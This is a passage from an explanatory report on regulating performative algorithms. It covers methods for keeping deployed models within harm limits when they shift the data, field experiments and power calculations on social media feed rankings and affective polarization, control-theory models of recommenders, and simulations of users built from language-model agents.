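| Scenario optimization | Probability of a bad outcome in the induced distribution | That the response is weak enough; no model of it | Settles on a decision that meets the limit it induces | Yes |

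Yan and Cao's method suits limits that a company can calculate from the model alone. In one of their examples, an investor caps the share of her money in any one asset, and her purchases can lower the returns she is trying to predict. The radio app could use the method to cap its share of music, but not to set a minimum for B's share without first knowing how listeners respond.

Their algorithm raises a multiplier on the limit while the model is breaking it, much as Palit and colleagues' simulated lender did. To learn how the data respond, it deploys both the current model and a slightly altered one in each round. The total violation over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If it were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it would be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so people would have experienced ten times as much harm in total even though the average per round fell from 0.1 to 0.01. Rounds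 below the limit also offset rounds above it in this total, which wouldn't help someone harmed in a bad round.

A limit is harder to meet when it shifts in response to the decision. Suppose a bus company must meet demand that requires 20 buses plus half a bus for every bus it runs, because better service attracts passengers. If it runs 20, it needs 30. If it then runs 30, it needs 35, then 37.5, with the number approaching 40. Wang and colleagues' method of repeated optimization works this way, with each round using the limit that the previous decision produced. The company gets closer each time but still has too few buses in every round. If each extra bus attracted enough passengers to fill more than one bus, the company would never catch up.

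Zhu and Han's method has the same delay. In each round, the operator collects cases from the current population, chooses the best decision that would have been acceptable in all of them, and deploys it. For a decision with a single adjustable setting, 90 cases are enough to be 99% confident that it breaks the requirement at most 5% of the time. But this confidence applies only to the population that produced the cases, and deploying the new decision changes that population. The operator can run the method without a model of people's behavior, but to know in advance that it will settle, the operator has to know that people's response is weak, which the method doesn't measure.

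Li and colleagues come closest to a limit that holds at every step. Their method adjusts a threshold, λ, starting from a value at which the loss is zero, and loosens it only when the following sum stays within the limit α:

$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{old}},\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The first term is the loss that the new threshold would have caused in the current data. The second, $c$, allows for sampling error. The last allows for people's response, and τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity of the losses to the threshold. Suppose a lender with a limit of 0.30 considers lowering its threshold from 0.60 to 0.55. If the loss in current data would be 0.20, $c$ is 0.03 and τ is 1.4, the sum is 0.20 + 0.03 + 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.30, so 0.55 is the lowest threshold the lender can choose in this step. It then collects new data and repeats the calculation, stopping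 when the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

In a simulated test, a lender automatically approved applicants with a low predicted risk and sent the rest to human reviewers. At most 30% of all applicants could be automatically approved and then fall seriously behind on their payments. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 30 percentage points whenever this would get them approved. The lender started by sending everyone to reviewers and loosened its threshold step by step. With a large enough τ, it stayed within the limit and ended fairly close to it.

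The limit in this test protects the lender and is quite loose, because half of the applicants in the dataset were people who fell behind. The lender could approve 60% of those people and still comply. A regulator could use the same method to protect borrowers if it could measure the harm to each borrower and find a threshold that causes no harm. The mathematics also assumes that the population depends only on the current threshold. The radio app doesn't fit this assumption, because a fixed mix of 70% music would drive B further away each round.

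### Learning the response without causing the harm

The main objection to these methods is that a company has to learn how people respond, and it usually learns by deploying models that may harm them. Palit and colleagues considered this indefensible for lending. The objection is strongest where the harm is irreversible. If the company behind the radio app loses most listeners in B while learning how quickly they leave, a better model next year may not bring them back.

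Cautious updates like those of Li and colleagues are a good answer if someone can supply the bound on sensitivity. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field and then choosing a τ well above it. In their test they could check the bound, about 1.4, because they had programmed the applicants' response. Some lower values of τ also kept the final loss within the limit, but a real lender couldn't rely on that. Setting τ very high is safe but can leave the lender stuck at its starting point. This problem is worse for limits on extreme losses, because limiting the average of the worst 10% of losses instead of the overall average requires a τ ten times the sensitivity.

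Hardt shows that ordinary retraining can sometimes reveal very quickly how strongly people respond. In the watch-time example with δ = 1, the predictions went from 0 to 5 and then to 8.75. The second change was 0.75 times the first, and multiplying by $1+\delta$ gives 1.5, which is the true $k$. The platform could therefore stop after two rounds and calculate where retraining would lead. This works only if video quality and people's responsiveness stay the same between rounds. If a holiday or a competitor's launch also changed watch time, the platform would mistake part of that change for a response to its predictions.

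A company could also limit the harm by trying a model on a few people first, but they may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a new model in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in San Francisco behave as the model predicts, which makes it look accurate, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

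Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong such a model can be, based partly on the share of pilot users who changed their behavior. They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their example, which uses German employment records, a job center sends people to training when a model predicts they will be unemployed for a long time. As the center sends more people to training, the guarantee on how well the model describes the population gets weaker.

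The remaining option is to learn from predictions the company has already made. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes recording each prediction along with the person's features and eventual outcome, then training a model to predict the outcome from the features and the prediction. This model can estimate what would have happened if the same person had received a different prediction.

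Like ELF, this depends on records in which similar people received different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify some situations where that happens. The simplest is randomness in the predictions, such as noise that a company adds to protect privacy. Rounding can help too, because two nearly identical people may receive different predictions if they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

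The radio app has no such records because everyone hears the same mix. It could create them by playing 65% music to some listeners and 70% to others, chosen at random, and recording who leaves. Small differences like this do little harm, but their effects take a lot of data to measure. The app would need about 6,700 listeners from B in each version to distinguish a monthly departure rate of 5% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards.

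Logged predictions also miss spillovers, just as ELF's records do. If listeners leave because their friends have left, an experiment on a few thousand of them will underestimate how many would leave after a full release. The company has to keep the records from the start, because it can't reconstruct an old model's random predictions later. So a regulator that wanted this evidence would have to require the logs before anyone knew which harm to look for.

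## Social media feeds: what field experiments measured

The radio app could learn how listeners respond by giving some of them a slightly different mix. Researchers have run similar experiments on social media feeds, where a ranking algorithm decides which posts each user sees first. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether ranking increases affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

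Surveys measure this gap with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates her own party's supporters at 75 and the other party's at 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. A regulator could limit how many degrees a feed adds to the average gap. But the gap also shrinks if people come to like their own side less, so a regulator who cares about hostility toward opponents should track ratings of the other party separately.

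The first large experiments suggested that limiting feed algorithms would do little to reduce polarization. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics who changed consenting users' feeds for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched users of both platforms to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Some critics had proposed this change as a way to improve Facebook, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Both changes altered what people saw, but neither had a detectable effect on affective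 polarization.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Showing people fewer posts from like-minded friends is an indirect way to reduce hostility, since many of those posts may not be hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X (formerly Twitter), and a language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the posts participants saw.

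The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 took part in a test of moving hostile posts down the feed and 529 in a test of adding more of them near the top. Each test had its own control group. The researchers deleted no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship, one of them told Northeastern University.

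People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer at the end, while people who saw 23% more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Those who saw more also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed, though not in the survey afterward.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the interval for the cooling is wider. A test with this much noise would detect a true effect of 2 degrees only about half the time. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

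Piccardi and colleagues also admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. If hostile posts have no effect on the excluded people, the average warming across everyone screened would be about 1.5 degrees. Cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing them by 23% had effects of similar size, but the intervals are too wide to show how feelings depend on their number, so a regulator couldn't use these results to convert a limit on polarization into a limit on posts.

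### Five other rankings, tested for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Their extension gave each person either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives:

- one that promoted constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or curiosity
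- one that did the same and also demoted toxic posts
- one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- one that replaced them with posts a language model expected both parties' supporters to value
- one that added posts from credible news organizations.

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees. The index is broader than the gap because it also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party. In the United States, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so 1.5 degrees is about two and a half years' growth.

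Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X. But the 2.1 degrees was the change in how people rated the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side. Participants in the Stray study became warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own, so their ratings of the other side must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees.

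The evidence for even this small effect is moderate. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes the researchers registered in advance, and the result was significant at the 5% level. If the rankings had no effect on any of the ten, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 40%. Polarization fell under all five rankings, which supports the finding, but the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that group had been unusually polarized by chance, every ranking would have looked effective. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between rankings.

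The rankings reduced time spent by about 22 seconds per day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. A company that wants to maximize time spent might therefore adopt some of these rankings voluntarily on X, but would probably need a rule or a penalty to do so on Facebook. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the ranking that challenged stereotypes and the one that added news, though adding news also produced one of the two clearest falls in polarization.

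None of this had a detectable effect on support for partisan violence. If a regulator wants to prevent violence, limiting affective polarization may not help much.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately, in each case comparing users who switched feeds with users who had started on the same feed and kept it.

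| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in percentage points | Effect of switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching off moved them by about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison had three times as many people, so it would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 back in the other direction.

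Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for switching on of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, on an index that also includes partisanship. This result doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

The findings also show that political opinions can move while feelings about the parties stay the same. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm may have pushed the parties' opinions further apart, which would not have breached a limit on affective polarization alone.

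The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks ranking for engagement could amplify other political orientations elsewhere. A regulator who wanted a politically neutral rule could limit the size of the shift in either direction.

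### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why their views didn't shift back. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. About 24 in every 100 posts in those feeds came from conservative accounts, 60% more than the 15 in every 100 for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

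If they had then switched the algorithm off, they would have kept seeing those posts. This path dependence would help explain the null results from 2020, when most participants had used Facebook's algorithm for years. A 2018 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook did reduce political polarization, perhaps because deactivation also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare switching off a feed in an experiment to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop using it for a week. The users' fluency would barely change, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

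The evidence for path dependence on X is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The effects of switching it on and switching it off were measured in different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they like to have over what they read.

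If the explanation is right, a limit that a regulator enforces only after seeing harm has two weaknesses. Suppose the regulator allows a feed algorithm to shift political views by at most 0.10 standard deviations. An auditor who tested the algorithm by switching it off for some existing users would estimate an effect of about 0.02 and approve it, even though switching it on had moved people by 0.12. If the auditor found the violation, an order to switch the algorithm off would stop it from prompting new follows but leave the old ones in place.

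The platform could ask users to review the accounts they followed after a recommendation, but only if it had recorded which follows began that way. It would be better to test a new ranking algorithm before most people have used it, by introducing it to a small random group first and keeping another random group on the old one for a year or more. The platform has to set aside the second group at launch, because once everyone has used the new ranking, there is nobody left to compare with.

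### When everyone else's feed stays the same

Even a well-timed experiment has a problem if it randomizes individuals. Someone with a new ranking still sees posts by friends and creators whose own feeds haven't changed. Let $Y(z,p)$ be the average thermometer gap among people who have the new ranking ($z=1$) or the old one ($z=0$) when a share $p$ of all users has the new one. An experiment on a tiny fraction of users estimates the first of these quantities, but a limit on polarization applies to the second:

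$$Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(1,1) - Y(0,0).$$

The experiment's estimate differs from the effect of a full release because of the spillover from everyone else's new ranking. Suppose the new ranking directly lowers a user's gap by 1.5 degrees. If everyone else's use of it lowers her gap by another 1.5 degrees, a full release will reduce the average gap by 3 degrees. If their use raises her gap by 1 degree, the release will reduce the average gap by only 0.5 degrees, and if their use raises her gap by 2 degrees, the release will increase polarization. The experiment would estimate a fall of 1.5 degrees in all three cases.

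Spillovers can be larger than direct effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a nationwide US experiment in which a Facebook message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Measuring only direct effects would have missed more than 80% of the total.

Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to strengthen their result, because less polarized users share less polarizing content and creators might write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues likewise think experiments on individuals usually underestimate the effects of social media. In the 2020 experiments, for instance, people with a chronological feed still saw posts their friends had found through the algorithm.

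Experiments can also overstate how much a change would help across a whole platform. X's "community notes", which attach user-written fact-checks to misleading posts, reduced sharing considerably in experiments. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 election predicted that the notes would barely reduce total exposure to misinformation, because popular accounts spread many posts before a note appears. Later observational work found that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation much. Spillovers could also make a new ranking less effective if, for example, creators learned to write hostile posts that its classifiers didn't recognize.

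### Randomizing whole communities

Researchers can include spillovers by changing the feeds of people who interact with one another all at once. In graph cluster randomization, they divide a social network into clusters with many connections within each and few between them, then randomly assign each cluster to the new ranking or the old one. If a person's cluster gets the new ranking and includes most of her friends, her experience will be close to what a full release would produce.

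Platforms have tested their own products for years by randomizing groups of users rather than individuals, and *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a recent method for forming groups that keep spillovers inside them. Academic examples are rarer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to one experiment that randomized Reddit communities and another that randomized Mexican municipalities to study political information in Facebook ads. Browser extensions aren't suited to this because they change the feeds of scattered volunteers. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to using them, acknowledges that they can't change the experiences of whole groups together.

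Researchers could also vary the share of people in each community who get the new ranking. If users with the old ranking ended up less polarized in communities where 80% of people had the new one than in communities where 20% did, the difference would show a spillover from the new ranking to people who didn't get it.

Even this would miss some effects. A commentator with five million followers has readers in every cluster, so she has little reason to change how she writes if only a few clusters reward it. To observe her response, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of her audience, perhaps in a whole country, which would leave few comparable countries as controls.

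### How many people a test needs

Small effects require large experiments. To detect a difference of δ standard deviations between two equal groups 80% of the time, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. For δ = 0.03, this is about 17,400 per group, or nearly 35,000 in total.

Asking people the same questions before the experiment reduces this number, because researchers can then subtract much of the existing variation. If the answers before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls by 64%. Randomizing whole communities instead of individuals raises it, because people in the same community tend to resemble one another. The last column of this table assumes that each community has 1,000 people and that differences between communities account for 1% of the variation in feelings.

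| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | With baseline answers | With whole communities and no baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,100 | 400 | 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 | 69,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 | 192,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 57,000 | 1,700,000 |

A large platform could easily change the feeds of 192,000 people in each group. Surveying them would be harder, though the platform could survey fewer people per community if it included more communities.

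Sample size also determines how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose the law allows a feed to raise affective polarization by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and the platform has to prove with 95% confidence that it complies. With 1,400 people in each group and no baseline answers, a feed with no effect would fail this test about 80% of the time. If the regulator had to prove a violation instead, it would fail to do so about 80% of the time for a feed with twice the permitted effect. With 17,400 people per group, both error rates fall to about 12%. If a law set the limit without specifying a sample size, the outcome would depend mostly on chance and on who bears the burden of proof.

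### What a regulator could enforce

Regulating one company by setting a legal limit on a country's average affective polarization wouldn't work. Politicians, television and other platforms also affect that average, and nobody could tell from it alone how much a particular feed had contributed.

The difference between randomly assigned groups is a better measure because it isolates the effect of the feed. A regulator could enforce a limit on this difference if the rules set the survey questions and sample size in advance and an outside organization collected the answers. The regulator should also require separate results for policy views and for feelings about each party. The limit would cover only the feed's direct effect unless the platform randomized whole communities.

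The content of a feed is much easier to measure than its effect on users' feelings. Gauthier and colleagues examined the feeds of several hundred participants and found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organizations were 58% less likely to appear there. A regulator could cap such differences, or the share of hostile posts, and check compliance every week.

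Exposure is only a proxy for harm, and measuring it depends on software that classifies posts. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. A platform required to promote nuance under that measure could have complied by promoting long comments. Limits on exposure therefore need occasional experiments to check that they still affect people's attitudes.

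Only the platforms can run the community experiments that would measure the effect of changing everyone's feed. Unless they do so, voluntarily or because the law requires it, regulators will have to estimate this effect with simulated feeds, which rely on assumptions about how people influence one another.

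## Social media feeds: models with a limit on polarization

In a model, researchers can change everyone's feed at once, which they can't do in an experiment on scattered volunteers. Many who build such models borrow from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. A control system has a state that someone wants to influence, such as a room's temperature, and an input that they choose, such as the heat. In models of feeds, the state is everyone's opinions and the input is the content the platform recommends.

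These models mostly concern opinion polarization, meaning the spread of opinions in a population or their division into distant clusters. The field experiments mostly measured feelings about political parties instead.

### How opinions move

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, use a standard rule for updating opinions. For user $i$ and a single topic, it is

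$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\Big[\sum_j a_{ij}x_j(t) + b_i r_i(t)\Big].$$

Opinions run from −1 to 1. The first term pulls the user back to her initial opinion, and $\lambda_i$ is her stubbornness. She gives weight $a_{ij}$ to each user $j$'s current opinion, including her own, and weight $b_i$ to recommended content with stance $r_i$. For each user, these weights add up to 1.

The simplest measure of polarization is the variance of opinions:

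$$P = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

Suppose two groups of equal size start at 0.3 and −0.3, which gives a variance of 0.09. Everyone's stubbornness is 0.2. Each user gives weight 0.6 to her own group's opinion, 0.1 to the other group's and 0.3 to recommended content. If the platform always recommends to each user the most extreme content on her side, the first group moves to 0.42, then to 0.468, and settles at 0.5. The variance rises to 0.25.

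If a quarter of recommendations are instead varied content that averages 0, the groups settle at 0.4 and −0.4, with a variance of 0.16. Half of the recommendations would have to be varied content to keep polarization at its starting level.

Variety also lowers the platform's engagement if people prefer content they agree with. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) assumes that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion times the content's stance. By that measure, engagement in the example falls from 0.5 without variety to 0.3 with a quarter of varied content and 0.15 with half. De Pasquale and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in simulations of 100 users. They acknowledge that their formula leaves out engagement with content that enrages people.

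Polarization can be measured in ways other than variance, and a legal limit would have to specify one measure. Schüepp and colleagues measure how clearly opinions divide into clusters. Two tight groups at 0.05 and −0.05 would get the highest possible score, although their variance is only 0.0025. Other researchers penalize squared opinions, which measure distance from neutrality. If everyone held the same opinion of 0.8, the variance would be zero but the average squared opinion would be 0.64.

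### Rewarding engagement and penalizing polarization

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, put both aims into one objective. For one user and one topic, the platform chooses the stance of its recommendations, $u$, to minimize the total over time of

$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x-x_{eq})^2 + w_X\,u^2.$$

The first term rewards engagement, and the second penalizes polarization, measured as squared distance from neutrality. The third penalizes moving the user away from $x_{eq}$, the opinion she would settle on without recommendations, and the last penalizes strong recommendations. The full version covers many users and topics, and also penalizes recommending different content to connected users.

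Mariano and Frasca prove that opinions settle under the best policy if

$$w_P + w_D > \frac{w_E^2}{4w_X}.$$

For any opinion $x$, the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is $u = w_E x/(2w_X)$. Its engagement minus the cost of the recommendation itself is $w_E^2x^2/(4w_X)$. The platform gains from making opinions more extreme if the penalties on the left are smaller than this amount, and loses if they are larger. Because $w_E$ is squared, doubling the weight on engagement quadruples the penalties needed to offset it.

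In a simplified example, each user's opinion is pulled equally toward her initial view and toward the recommended content. Two groups have initial views of 0.3 and −0.3 and don't influence each other. With $w_E = 6$, $w_D = 4$ and $w_X = 1$, the condition requires a polarization weight above 5.

| Polarization weight, $w_P$ | Recommended content | Opinions settle at | Variance | Engagement, $xu$ |
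|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | More and more extreme | They don't settle | No limit | No limit |
| 6 | ±0.60 | ±0.45 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 7 | ±0.30 | ±0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | ±0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |

At a weight of 5 or less, the platform's score keeps improving as opinions grow, so no best policy exists. In some of Mariano and Frasca's examples, a best policy exists but makes opinions more and more extreme. In one of these, the reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties, so the platform's score doesn't get worse as opinions grow. Real opinions can't grow forever, and they do so here only because the model doesn't bound them. The result is better read as a warning that the objective no longer discourages extreme opinions.

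A stable design can still polarize people. A weight of 6 satisfies the condition, but the variance is more than twice the 0.09 it would be without recommendations.

The follow-up *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a penalty for recommending content far from the user's current opinion. In the simplified case, a polarization weight of 4 would be stable if the new penalty's weight were above 1/3. But the penalty can't ensure stability when $w_E$ is greater than $w_P + w_D + w_X$, because a platform could then avoid any mismatch penalty by matching each user's opinion exactly and still benefit from extreme views.

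*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), the third paper in the series, simulates a working design for 20 users and three topics. The engagement weight was 0.6, well below the condition's limit of roughly 2.9. Opinions settled at the calculated values, even when the recommendations for each group used only the opinions of that group and its neighbors. But the simulated platform had every user's opinion on every topic and exact data on how users influenced one another. A real platform has to estimate both from clicks while the network changes.

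### Capping exposure instead

Like the penalties that Ramirez and colleagues criticize, a polarization weight doesn't specify how much harm is allowed. To keep the variance in the table at or below 0.16, a platform would need a weight of at least 6.25, and it could calculate that number only if it knew how people respond.

A hard limit on content avoids this calculation. In 2019, Celis and co-authors proposed capping how much of a user's feed can come from one type of content. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the reverse, a minimum exposure to each type:

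$$\sum_k \pi(k)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{item } k \text{ is in group } j] \ge \varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the chance that a user sees position $k$, so a platform can't comply by putting the required posts at the bottom. With only two types of content, a 25% minimum for one is the same as a 75% cap on the other.

This kind of rule can also reduce engagement less than random variety does, because the platform can choose the most relevant posts of each type. For example, a football fan might read an opposing view on public funding for stadiums but skip one on farm subsidies. De Pasquale and colleagues still think it is more natural to penalize unfairness in the objective and judge fairness over time, because enforcing it at every step may sharply reduce short-term engagement.

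Exposure is still only a proxy for opinions. Suppose users in the first example gave recommended content a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and their own group 0.5 instead of 0.6. With a quarter of the content varied, the variance would settle at 0.19 instead of 0.16. A platform could therefore follow the exposure rule exactly and still exceed a polarization limit of 0.16.

### Simulated users who read posts

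The equations above reduce each post to a number. Some researchers instead use language models to simulate users who can read and write posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users profiles based on a US election survey. Each user could write posts about news stories, repost, and follow other users. It saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't follow.

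Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows were between members of the same party. Attention was highly concentrated, with 10% of users holding at least three-quarters of all followers and 10% of posts getting 90% of reposts. The evidence for the third problem, amplified extremes, is much weaker. More partisan users had more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

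Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies:

| Intervention | Same-party follows | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | No reduction | Large fall | Increased |
| Give less prominence to heavily reposted content | No measurable effect | Smaller fall | No measurable effect |
| Promote posts from the other party | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
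| Promote posts that show empathy or reasoning | Fell from 92% to 87% | Slight rise | Large fall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Hide user biographies | Little effect | Slight rise | Little effect |

No remedy helped with all three problems, and the two most effective ones each made another problem worse. A regulator who limited only the concentration of attention might push platforms toward chronological feeds, which gave partisan users a larger advantage in this simulation.

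Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come from the way networks grow through emotional reposting, and not mainly from algorithms. Their basic platform is a poor test of this, because an algorithm filled half of each feed with popular posts. The chronological version is a better test, and same-party clustering persisted in it. The study measured who followed and reposted whom, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinions would change.

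*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents who discussed remote work and could change their opinions. In some runs the platform suggested new connections, and in others it showed individual posts to agents outside the poster's network. The variance of opinions ended at 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

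But agents with recommendations also saw more posts. When every run ended at the same total number of exposures, the gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. With only ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of about 0.15, the remaining gap is uncertain. This comparison helps explain why recommendations polarize, but if a recommender polarizes people by getting them to read more, a regulator should still count that as part of the recommender's harm.

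### When opposing views repel people

All the equations so far assume that people move toward the content they see. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Araújo compared a platform that showed people views similar to their own, one that showed a neutral selection, and one that showed controversial views some distance from their own. When users moved toward nearby views and ignored distant ones, the neutral platform reduced fragmentation, while the platform that showed similar views preserved echo chambers.

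Araújo then assumed that views at least 0.9 away from a person's own, on a scale from −1 to 1, push that person in the opposite direction. This reversed the ranking of the platforms. The neutral platform ended with a variance of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, compared with 0.89 for the controversial platform and 0.66 for the one that favored similar views. By the time the population had split into two camps at about 0.6 and −0.6, half of a neutral feed came from the opposing camp and repelled its readers, compared with less than 1% of the feed on the platform that favored similar views.

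Under this assumption, requiring a minimum of opposing content would increase polarization. The platforms' ranking by polarization also changes over time. The controversial platform separated the camps fastest at first but slowed down near the extremes, and showing similar views delayed the separation without preventing it.

Araújo says the evidence for repulsion is mixed. Some studies that follow social networks over time support it, while laboratory experiments find little sign of it. In a field experiment he cites, Republicans who saw liberal content for a month became more conservative, but in other experiments, exposure to opposing views reduced polarization or had no effect. A regulator would have to determine whether repulsion occurs for the users and content at issue before choosing between a minimum and a maximum for opposing views.

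Using language models as agents doesn't avoid the problem, because different models react differently to opposing views. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that after reading a message from the other side, agents moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. A researcher's choice of model therefore affects how often opposing views backfire, perhaps without the researcher realizing it. Tone also mattered, since adding one dismissive sentence to a post cut the average movement toward its author from 0.23 to 0.06.

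### Do language-model agents predict what people do?

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct check in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They simulated 13,835 X users and added verified news to their feeds. The share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news rose from 1.1% to 7.6% with two added posts out of 40, and to 12.0% with four. An earlier experiment on real people's feeds found an effect in the same direction and of similar size per percentage point of added news.

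This is encouraging but narrow. The earlier experiment measured how much news people watched, and the simulation counted actions such as likes, so neither measured opinions. The largest effect in the simulation, a rise to 40.8% when the two added posts moved to the top of the feed, wasn't part of the comparison with people. That rise may partly reflect how a language model reads a long list of posts.

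The wider evidence is also mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which agents reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing, and others in which agents varied less than people do or gave different results when researchers repeated the test. Too little variation is a particular problem for research on polarization, because that research often measures variance. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which interventions to test on people. As with simulated lending, a regulator could use simulations to find rules that might backfire, but not to certify that a feed is safe.

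### Is steering opinions manipulation?

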